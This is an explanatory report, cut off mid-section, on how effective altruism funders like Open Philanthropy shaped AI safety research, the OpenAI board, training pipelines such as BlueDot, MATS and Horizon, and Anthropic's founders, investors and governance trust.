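# Effective altruism's ties to AI safety organizations, AI companies and their funding

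## The first grants: MIRI, OpenAI and university groups

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Its adherents compare causes as well as charities, asking how much a problem matters, how many people already work on it and how much good extra money would do. Global poverty was an early priority. AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, became another because even an unlikely catastrophe can rank highly by these criteria when few people are trying to prevent it.

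Most of the grants described here came through Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, inspired by the philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Good Ventures partnered with GiveWell, and in 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money.

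Open Philanthropy (2017) argued for AI as a cause because it considered AI one of very few fields that could change the world. It expected the results to be good on the whole but worried about accidents and deliberate misuse. It said that few people worked on those risks full-time and that a funder outside academia, industry and government might be well placed to help. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

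### MIRI: a grant despite the reviews

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was arguing about AI risk long before there was money for it. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spent years publicizing the problem, and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Karnofsky published a critique of the institute in 2012, but Open Philanthropy says its conversations with MIRI were part of the reason it looked into AI risk at all. The funder also described MIRI as part of the EA community and close to its own values.

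MIRI's main research program, "Agent Foundations", was highly theoretical. Much of it concerned logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. Another part concerned how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own. The work did not belong to any established academic subfield, so few people were qualified to judge it, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy created a process to review it.

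MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, to see what an additional hire would contribute. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and two of them read each of the first four papers in detail. Outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, also reviewed those four. The fifth item, a result on "logical induction", got only internal reviews because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare impressions.

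Reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper on proof-producing software was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk, and they agreed strongly that it was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

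Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It made a grant partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment, since Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. It valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and it hoped for better from MIRI's new machine learning agenda. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Some of the money compensated MIRI for staff time spent on the review. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the one that best signaled its attitude.

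MIRI (2016) accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable but disputed the judgment on two of the papers, which had led directly to the logical induction result. The next grant gave this reply some support. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, a larger and earlier grant than it had planned. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. This reviewer cared about AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was highly regarded by at least one close advisor. Nobody with comparable credentials had been so enthusiastic before.

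Open Philanthropy acknowledged that one review was a thin basis for multiplying MIRI's yearly grant by two and a half, and said it would not usually fund a lab on that ground alone. Most of its advisors' arguments still left it skeptical of MIRI's research. But it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", a weaker claim but the one that matters to a funder looking for long shots. Another reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more AI grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

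Open Philanthropy then made two more general support grants to MIRI, meaning money not tied to a particular project. The first, in February 2019, came to $2,652,500 over two years, including a later top-up. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that a Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. The same committee set the 2020 grant of $7,703,750, and Open Philanthropy again referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Yearly support had grown almost ninefold since 2016, although the published case for the research had barely changed after 2017.

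### OpenAI: $30 million and a board seat

In March 2017, between its first two grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit a little over a year old, and most of its work went into advancing AI rather than making it safe. The grant was eight times as large as MIRI's 2017 grant, which also ran for three years, and about twice the $14.6 million total of MIRI's four general support grants.

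OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement, under which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and said the case for the grant depended on it.

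Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, the organizations at the frontier would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It saw two such frontier organizations, OpenAI and DeepMind. Nobody could plan well a decade ahead, and a close relationship with one of them would help in many possible futures, so Open Philanthropy thought it was worth more than any single line of research. The grant was a small enough share of OpenAI's funding that Open Philanthropy did not worry about the dependence it saw in other grantees. It acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might turn out to be dangerous, but it no longer saw any clear conflict.

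Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance what it would want to know later:

- whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or its own thinking in concrete ways;
- whether OpenAI was still among the few leading AI research groups;
- how far the two organizations' leaders agreed about the main risks.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

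The write-up ends with a disclosure of personal ties. Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers by then, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both men had also sat on the panel that judged MIRI's papers the year before, when Amodei already worked at OpenAI. This does not show that the ties decided anything, and Christiano was in fact MIRI's best advocate on the panel. But Open Philanthropy lists talks with its technical advisors among the steps that led to the OpenAI grant, and its disclosure does not mention any recusal or explain how the conflict of interest was handled.

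#### What did the money buy?

Some observers thought $30 million was a bargain for the board seat, since it was about 3% of the $1 billion associated with OpenAI's launch. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if $30 million meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public backing. In his view, the two organizations were mainly validating each other. Hoffman worried that later donors would see the default EA funder supporting OpenAI alongside the safety groups and take this for a consensus that OpenAI was good for safety.

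The premise that $30 million was a token sum has not held up well. Elon Musk, OpenAI's biggest early backer, testified in 2026 that he gave it roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By comparison, $30 million was a major contribution, so the argument that the grant's small size pointed to a hidden motive is much weaker. But Hoffman had already argued, in reply to commenters, that if the money did matter, the grant had helped to scale up an organization whose mission he thought increased AI risk, which would be worse than a swap of endorsements.

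Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway, since it had been running for more than a year and had famous founders and large pledges. On their account, if the grant had been refused, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, sought investors and set up its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019, or else its other backers would have given more. Meanwhile, the board seat let Karnofsky make room for safety and governance concerns and press the other leaders to spend time on them.

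This refutes the idea that EA money created OpenAI. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the grant sped OpenAI up, since a lab with more money can run more experiments, and a visible endorsement may have drawn safety-minded researchers to work there. Some defenders accept the second point and count it in the grant's favor, because those researchers also did safety work. It is even harder to determine what OpenAI would have done differently without Karnofsky on its board. Defenders concede that one director's influence is difficult to isolate, and they describe his only in general terms. Settling the matter would require a list of decisions that went differently because of him, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy requested in its first review question.

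#### The board after Karnofsky

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board well past the three years that the grant covered. He left in the fall of 2021. John Loeber, who used archived web pages and tax filings for *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, could not date the departure more precisely. Loeber attributes it to a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, was helping her brother start a competitor, Anthropic. Helen Toner had joined the board that September. She was a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had moved to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank started with Open Philanthropy's money. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her as his successor. That may well be right, but one of his readers objected that the agreement about the seat had run for only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not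 installed her.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Four of its six members made the decision: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought this link was close enough to raise doubts about whether their votes were independent, though he accused nobody of acting on a conflict of interest. A majority required four of the six votes, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to remove Altman.

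The directors' stated reasons concerned honesty and oversight. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an account of the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an interview that Hetzner (2024) reported, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified in May 2026 that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them and whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

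Safety played a part in Altman's dismissal, but largely because it bore on whether he could be trusted. One red flag was the deployment of GPT-4 in India, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, and Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained about Altman's management. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Altman, by contrast, called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board gave him hardly any justification, Quartz (2026) reported. The trial did not settle the dispute. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but those claims were about OpenAI's shift toward profit.

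EA ties help explain how Toner came to be a plausible director, but they are weak evidence about why she or anyone else voted as they did. An earlier episode also counts against the idea that such ties controlled the board. According to press reporting quoted by Simon Willison in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the researchers who formed Anthropic asked the board to push Altman out before they left. They failed, even though Karnofsky was a director at the time.

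### University groups and PhD students

Unlike the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's early university grants were meant for field-building, which meant bringing more people into AI safety and making it a respectable subject within machine learning. The first large one, in August 2016, gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was so focused on the risks it cared about. It had also been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and thought that successful efforts had often included founding academic centers.

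Open Philanthropy attached a forecast to its grant to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence so that it could check its own judgment later. It estimated a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisors. In January 2021 it renewed its support for five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246, more than double the original grant.

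In 2017, Open Philanthropy made three grants to established machine learning professors. At Stanford, Percy Liang and three graduate students received $1,337,600 over four years for work on topics such as defending systems against adversarial attacks and getting them to recognize what they do not know. Open Philanthropy hoped for technical progress but listed a pipeline of younger researchers first among its goals. In July, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms received $2.4 million over four years, two-thirds of it for Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators and the rest for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. Open Philanthropy picked Bengio largely because many talented researchers passed through his lab (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In October, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley received two gifts totaling $1,450,016 to study how badly specified objectives make robots misbehave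 (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*).

These grants contrast oddly with Open Philanthropy's treatment of MIRI. The technical advisors also had reservations about parts of Bengio's plans, and Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most. Yet Bengio received all the money he said he could use, $400,000 a year, and both men were free to change direction. Open Philanthropy would probably not renew Bengio's grant, however, if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. With MIRI, it had cut the first grant to a third of the yearly sum under discussion because of disagreement over the research. The reason for the difference seems to be that Open Philanthropy funded the professors as much for their students and standing as for their ideas, and MIRI had few students and little standing in mainstream academia.

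These four early university grants total about $10.7 million, roughly a third of what OpenAI received. CSET launched in January 2019 with much more funding, $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the think tank as a way to get sound technical advice to policymakers, who in its view too often confused technological superiority with security. It also raises the concern that the attention might lead to premature regulation of AI.

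The Open Phil AI Fellowship directly funded PhD students in machine learning who wanted to make AI's long-term effects a central concern of their research. Open Philanthropy lists $1,245,000 for the 2018 class, $2,325,000 for 2019, $2,300,000 for 2020, $1,000,000 for 2021 and $1,840,000 for 2022, about $8.7 million in all for 40 students. It accepted seven of more than 180 applicants in the first year and four of 397 in 2021. Open Philanthropy left fellows to decide for themselves which research would be most valuable, and planned for them to meet once or twice a year to get to know one another as members of a field.

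## How EA programs bring people into alignment work

Open Philanthropy's university grants and PhD fellowships went to people who were already in machine learning. People from outside the field usually start with career advice or a local group, then take an introductory course, perhaps get a grant to live on while they retrain, join a research program with a mentor, and finally get a job. People with the right skills can skip several of these steps.

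Almost anyone can take the first step. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* offers free advice and job listings, and points readers toward technical research, policy, security, hardware and field-building. The nonprofit behind it grew out of the EA movement. People can also get advice in person at EA conferences. Madeleine L (2026), in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, collected tips mostly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford and summarized them as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Coefficient Giving has an open call for groups, events and career-advising services seeking funding, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

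The next step is a course, often from BlueDot Impact, which was founded in 2022 to teach AI safety. BlueDot had trained more than 4,500 people through its online courses by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Local groups also teach its curriculum. AI Safety Montréal's free *AGI Strategy course*, for example, takes 10 to 12 people through it on five Monday evenings. They read for about two hours beforehand and then discuss the material for three hours. The course requires no technical background, and the group tells people who are unsure whether it suits them to apply anyway.

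### BlueDot becomes a grantmaker

In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million, so this grant accounts for over a third of the total.

Open Philanthropy also ran its own program for people who wanted to spend some months moving into work on AI or biological risks. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating applications to the program jointly with BlueDot, but kept the final decision. On September 4 it handed the program over to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. BlueDot, which had itself received money from Coefficient about a year and a half earlier, now decided which individuals would get some of Coefficient's money.

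Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, all but 27 of them that year. The average of about $7,200 combines two very different programs. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* page offers $20,000 to $200,000 for a period of full-time work and gives an earlier count of 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, more than half the money in the November total. Most of the other grants are Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days to decide. Rapid Grants originally paid for computing. *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* explains that BlueDot's staff came to see them as small bets on talented people and sometimes suggested that someone apply.

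BlueDot can watch people work during its courses, and it decides on career grants in about two weeks, whereas Coefficient aimed for six. It also introduces founders to bigger funders, including Coefficient. But one organization may then teach a newcomer, judge their promise, pay for their retraining and recommend them to the next funder. Somebody who made a poor impression early on, or who thought the course was wrong about the main risks, would want other places to apply.

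The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund, made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. In September 2026, the investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, a more independent alternative based in Berlin that supports individuals at any career stage.

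### MATS and the jobs that follow

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, is much harder to get into. According to MATS, it pairs early-career researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Open Philanthropy was among its funders.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. MATS describes three stages of selection. First, a language model filtered out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. A model then scored the rest using rubrics. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Finally, the top 600 or so applied to particular mentors' groups, which ranked them.

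The score for research skills also depended on how closely an applicant's experience matched the work they applied to do. Directly relevant experience counted in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%. A superb researcher from a distant field could lose a fifth of the maximum total score. This is a sensible way to choose people who will be productive within 12 weeks, but it favors those who have already moved toward the field.

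According to MATS's own count, cited by Coefficient Giving, 80% of its former fellows go on to work on AI safety or security, some of them for AI companies or the US government. BlueDot's alumni include staff at the United Nations, major AI companies and the British government's AI safety institute. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 scholars and found 61% working full-time on AI safety within five months, with another 22% doing some safety-related work. A third were pursuing independent research, so they would need a grant rather than a salaried job.

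### What the alumni figures leave open

The 80% figure is an outcome, and the counterfactual effect of MATS could be much smaller. People apply because they already want to do this work, and MATS picks the applicants it considers most capable. Suppose 60% of the people it narrowly rejected also ended up in AI safety. The program would then have raised the chance of working in the field by about 20 percentage points. The 60% is invented, but MATS could look for the real number because about 480 people reached the last stage of the 2026 selection without getting one of the initial offers. Comparing those just below the cutoff with those just above it would give a far better estimate than surveying alumni.

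MATS's latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, covers only the 123 people who chose to answer. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented and treats the results as an upper bound. The employer figures are also hard to use. In the table, 83% to 100% of respondents, depending on the cohort, work at an AI safety organization and 50% to 100% at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap heavily. The written takeaways, however, put the share at safety organizations at 50–80% or more.

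The answers about how MATS helped are more informative. Respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skill (32 mentions), but a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) together received more than twice as many. A new skill adds to what the field can do, while a better résumé may partly help one candidate beat another to the same job. But averages can miss a few very large effects. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a report on a 2024 survey, a fifth of respondents described some additional impact, and several of them mentioned starting new research organizations.

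BlueDot has tried to better estimate what people would have done without its course by comparing their plans beforehand with what they did later. Of 342 people who took an early version, 123 were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Among the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted such a career, and BlueDot argued that the course helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest beforehand, and BlueDot believed that most of them would otherwise be doing something else. By BlueDot's own assessment, then, the clearest recruits were at most 6% of participants, though that could still be a very good result for a cheap online course.

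Not every job is clearly a gain for safety, since some alumni join AI companies and help make models more capable. Defenders of MATS respond with a deliberately pessimistic example. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a program that sends 500 people to each side still improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS's own records show about eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. The argument is a good one if the ratio is what matters, but it should not reassure anyone who thinks the main danger is the speed of AI progress, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers would still add to that speed.

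These counts also don't show how many alignment researchers entered through EA or identify with it. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many EA adherents have gravitated toward OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on safety. That could be true even if they were a minority of the safety researchers there. Someone can also take a BlueDot course or a MATS fellowship without any interest in EA.

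### Horizon and the fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the policy equivalent of MATS. Joan Gass and Remco Zwetsloot founded it in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for one or two years. Applicants write short answers, take a work test and interview. Opportunity Desk says Horizon grades application materials blind. Fellows get ten weeks of part-time training and a salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to Rutgers. By the summer of 2025, Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni.

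Open Philanthropy gave the Horizon Institute its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $17.4 million came through three charities that manage donor-advised funds, so the filings don't identify the original donors.

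In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Each of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, according to a summary of the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). A fellow in another senator's office had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain AI companies sooner. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries, but many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest.

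Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to the offices that host them. It told the Washington Examiner that both its fellows and its donors "span the ideological spectrum". Some evidence supports the claim about fellows. Horizon has placed nine with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The claim about donors is harder to check, because so much of the money came through donor-advised funds.

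The conflict-of-interest charge combines two complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of inserting its staffers into Congress. This fits the OpenAI case fairly well, but it fits less well with export controls on advanced chips, the policy the *Examiner* links most closely to the fellows. Those controls restrict sales by American technology companies, and the newspaper mentions Sam Altman among the critics. The stronger complaint is that a donor with firm views about AI can pay for staff in the offices that write AI policy. This matters even if Horizon never instructs anyone, because a fellow's expertise affects which problems an office notices.

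There is still no evidence that a fellow changed a particular law. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow supporting export controls at a House committee and another researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for top chips, but his office did not respond when the *Examiner* asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

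Horizon has kept growing. It recruited a 2027 cohort, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), and runs an online accelerator that can support people through a transition of 3 to 12 months, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the program had stayed in policy or public service, so a placement can matter long after the fellowship ends. Meanwhile, the political attack has become much broader. In September 2026 the Department of War, where Horizon has placed fellows, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Forlini reports.

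### Shared training and shared assumptions

Even if everyone in these programs acts in good faith, participants may come to agree for reasons that have little to do with evidence if they read the same syllabus, learn from mentors who know one another and apply to overlapping funders. Outsiders could then mistake their agreement for many independent judgments. The programs do overlap. BlueDot's chief executive is also a MATS mentor, and the projects suggested in MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* include persuading maths olympiad winners or elite military units to go "all-in" on AI safety. EA is also fairly homogeneous. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of its members leaned left, about 69% were male, 75% were white and the average age was 32, though these figures are for the whole movement, not for AI safety researchers.

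Defenders reply that few others were training people for this work when the programs began. Coefficient Giving says newcomers often struggled to find mentors and early research opportunities, so without MATS some of them might have had no training. It also concedes that much of the field's philanthropic money comes from it and that other donors could correct its blind spots.

People now have more ways into alignment work. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programs for people outside the usual academic and company routes. Most of these programs require neither a PhD nor previous machine learning publications. The Federation of American Scientists introduced its own AI policy fellows in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) drew its 2026 Washington fellows from various professions and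 disciplines, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

This is a good answer to the complaint that the field recruits only one kind of person, but a weaker answer to the worry about assumptions, because a nurse and a programmer who take the Montréal course both start with BlueDot's unit on "The race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their different backgrounds will help only if they can use them to challenge what they are taught. MATS, by contrast, gives lower scores to research experience from distant fields.

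## Anthropic's founders, investors and pledged wealth

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has closer ties to EA than any of its main rivals. Researchers who left OpenAI founded it in 2021 with the stated aim of putting safety first, and it went public on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It is connected to EA through its staff, its first investors, the trust that elects most of its board, and the shares its co-founders have promised to give away. The trust has moved away from EA since early 2025. The promised shares are now worth many times the total funding Coefficient Giving has ever directed.

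### Staff, and what the leaders say about EA

Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, were two of the four technical advisors on Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public but legally non-binding promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, was the 67th. Her former husband, William MacAskill, co-founded Giving What We Can and helped start EA. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that co-founder Jack Clark has also signed, and cites a 2019 blog post by co-founder Ben Mann titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Much of the public record on these ties comes from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

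Holden Karnofsky is the most direct link between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to help with safety strategy. Anthropic did not announce the hire, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the following month. He has worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, and led development of the version announced in February 2026.

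That same month, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They were still a small share of Anthropic's staff, which numbered 5,300 by November, and three of them were recruiters.

Anthropic's leaders have described the connection as slight. In a 2025 Wired article, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not identify with the label, which struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything". A widely read post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, accused them of evasiveness, citing the pledges, the investors and the trustees. Its author said the episode made him trust the company less to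 be honest when more was at stake.

Some replies defended the two women. One commenter pointed out that the pledges were more than ten years old and that people can care about doing good without belonging to the EA community. Others argued about whether Amodei could claim not to be an expert. Being married to an expert doesn't make her one, but critics quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which described both of them as excited about effective altruism. Several people thought quoting it was unfair. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said the company was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, but far less than an actual EA organization. The employee found the quotes misleading in isolation, but also knew how easily a journalist can make someone's old statements look hypocritical.

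The employee's description seems about right. Amodei can say what she identifies with, and a list of her relatives and investors can't refute that. But a reader who knew only the two quotes would not guess that a co-founder of EA's largest funder was working on the company's safety strategy. Despite these ties, some of Anthropic's strongest opponents are effective altruists, and one commenter wanted EA conferences to stop admitting the company's staff.

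### What became of the early investments

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of EA's biggest donors, led a second round of $580 million. FTX and its affiliates put in about $500 million of that for a stake of roughly 8%.

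FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024, about two-thirds of them in March for $884 million and the rest by June for $452 million. The roughly $1.3 billion in proceeds, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, went toward repaying creditors. The largest early investment from an EA donor therefore gave EA no lasting stake in the company. If the estate had kept the shares for its creditors, even a holding diluted to 2% by later share issues would have been worth about $30 billion at the 2026 offering.

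Moskovitz kept his shares for longer and was also a board observer, able to attend meetings but not vote. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid personally profiting from it, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, dates the transfer to November 2025 and says it covered a $500 million portion of the stake. It estimates the full stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company. If the transfer happened in early 2025, $500 million could have been the whole stake, since Anthropic was worth about $60 billion that February and 0.8% of that is $480 million.

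The transfer removes the couple's personal profit motive but not every conflict of interest. An unnamed nonprofit now holds shares probably worth billions of dollars, and outsiders cannot tell who controls them or whether the proceeds will go to AI safety groups. Still, the investment does not appear to have made Moskovitz reluctant to criticize the company. On the day of the offering, he said the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

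### Who elects the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic's commercial interests from overriding its public mission. According to Anthropic, the trustees elect a majority of the company's directors but own no shares in it and receive none of its profits. Existing trustees choose new ones.

In early 2025 all three trustees had links to EA or to charities that EA donors support. Zach Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil "Buddy" Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, had been a managing director at GiveWell. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell had supported for years. Bahl's link was the weakest, since she had worked in global health before EA existed, and a charity can accept GiveWell's money without sharing its philosophy.

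By late October 2026, only Shah, now the chair, remained from the earlier trustees, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs whom Anthropic had announced as a new trustee in January, was no longer listed.

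People who worried that the EA movement controlled the trust now have much less reason to. The change is less welcome to those who hoped the trustees would understand the technical dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

The trust's powers come from a special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock, two of which matter most for control:

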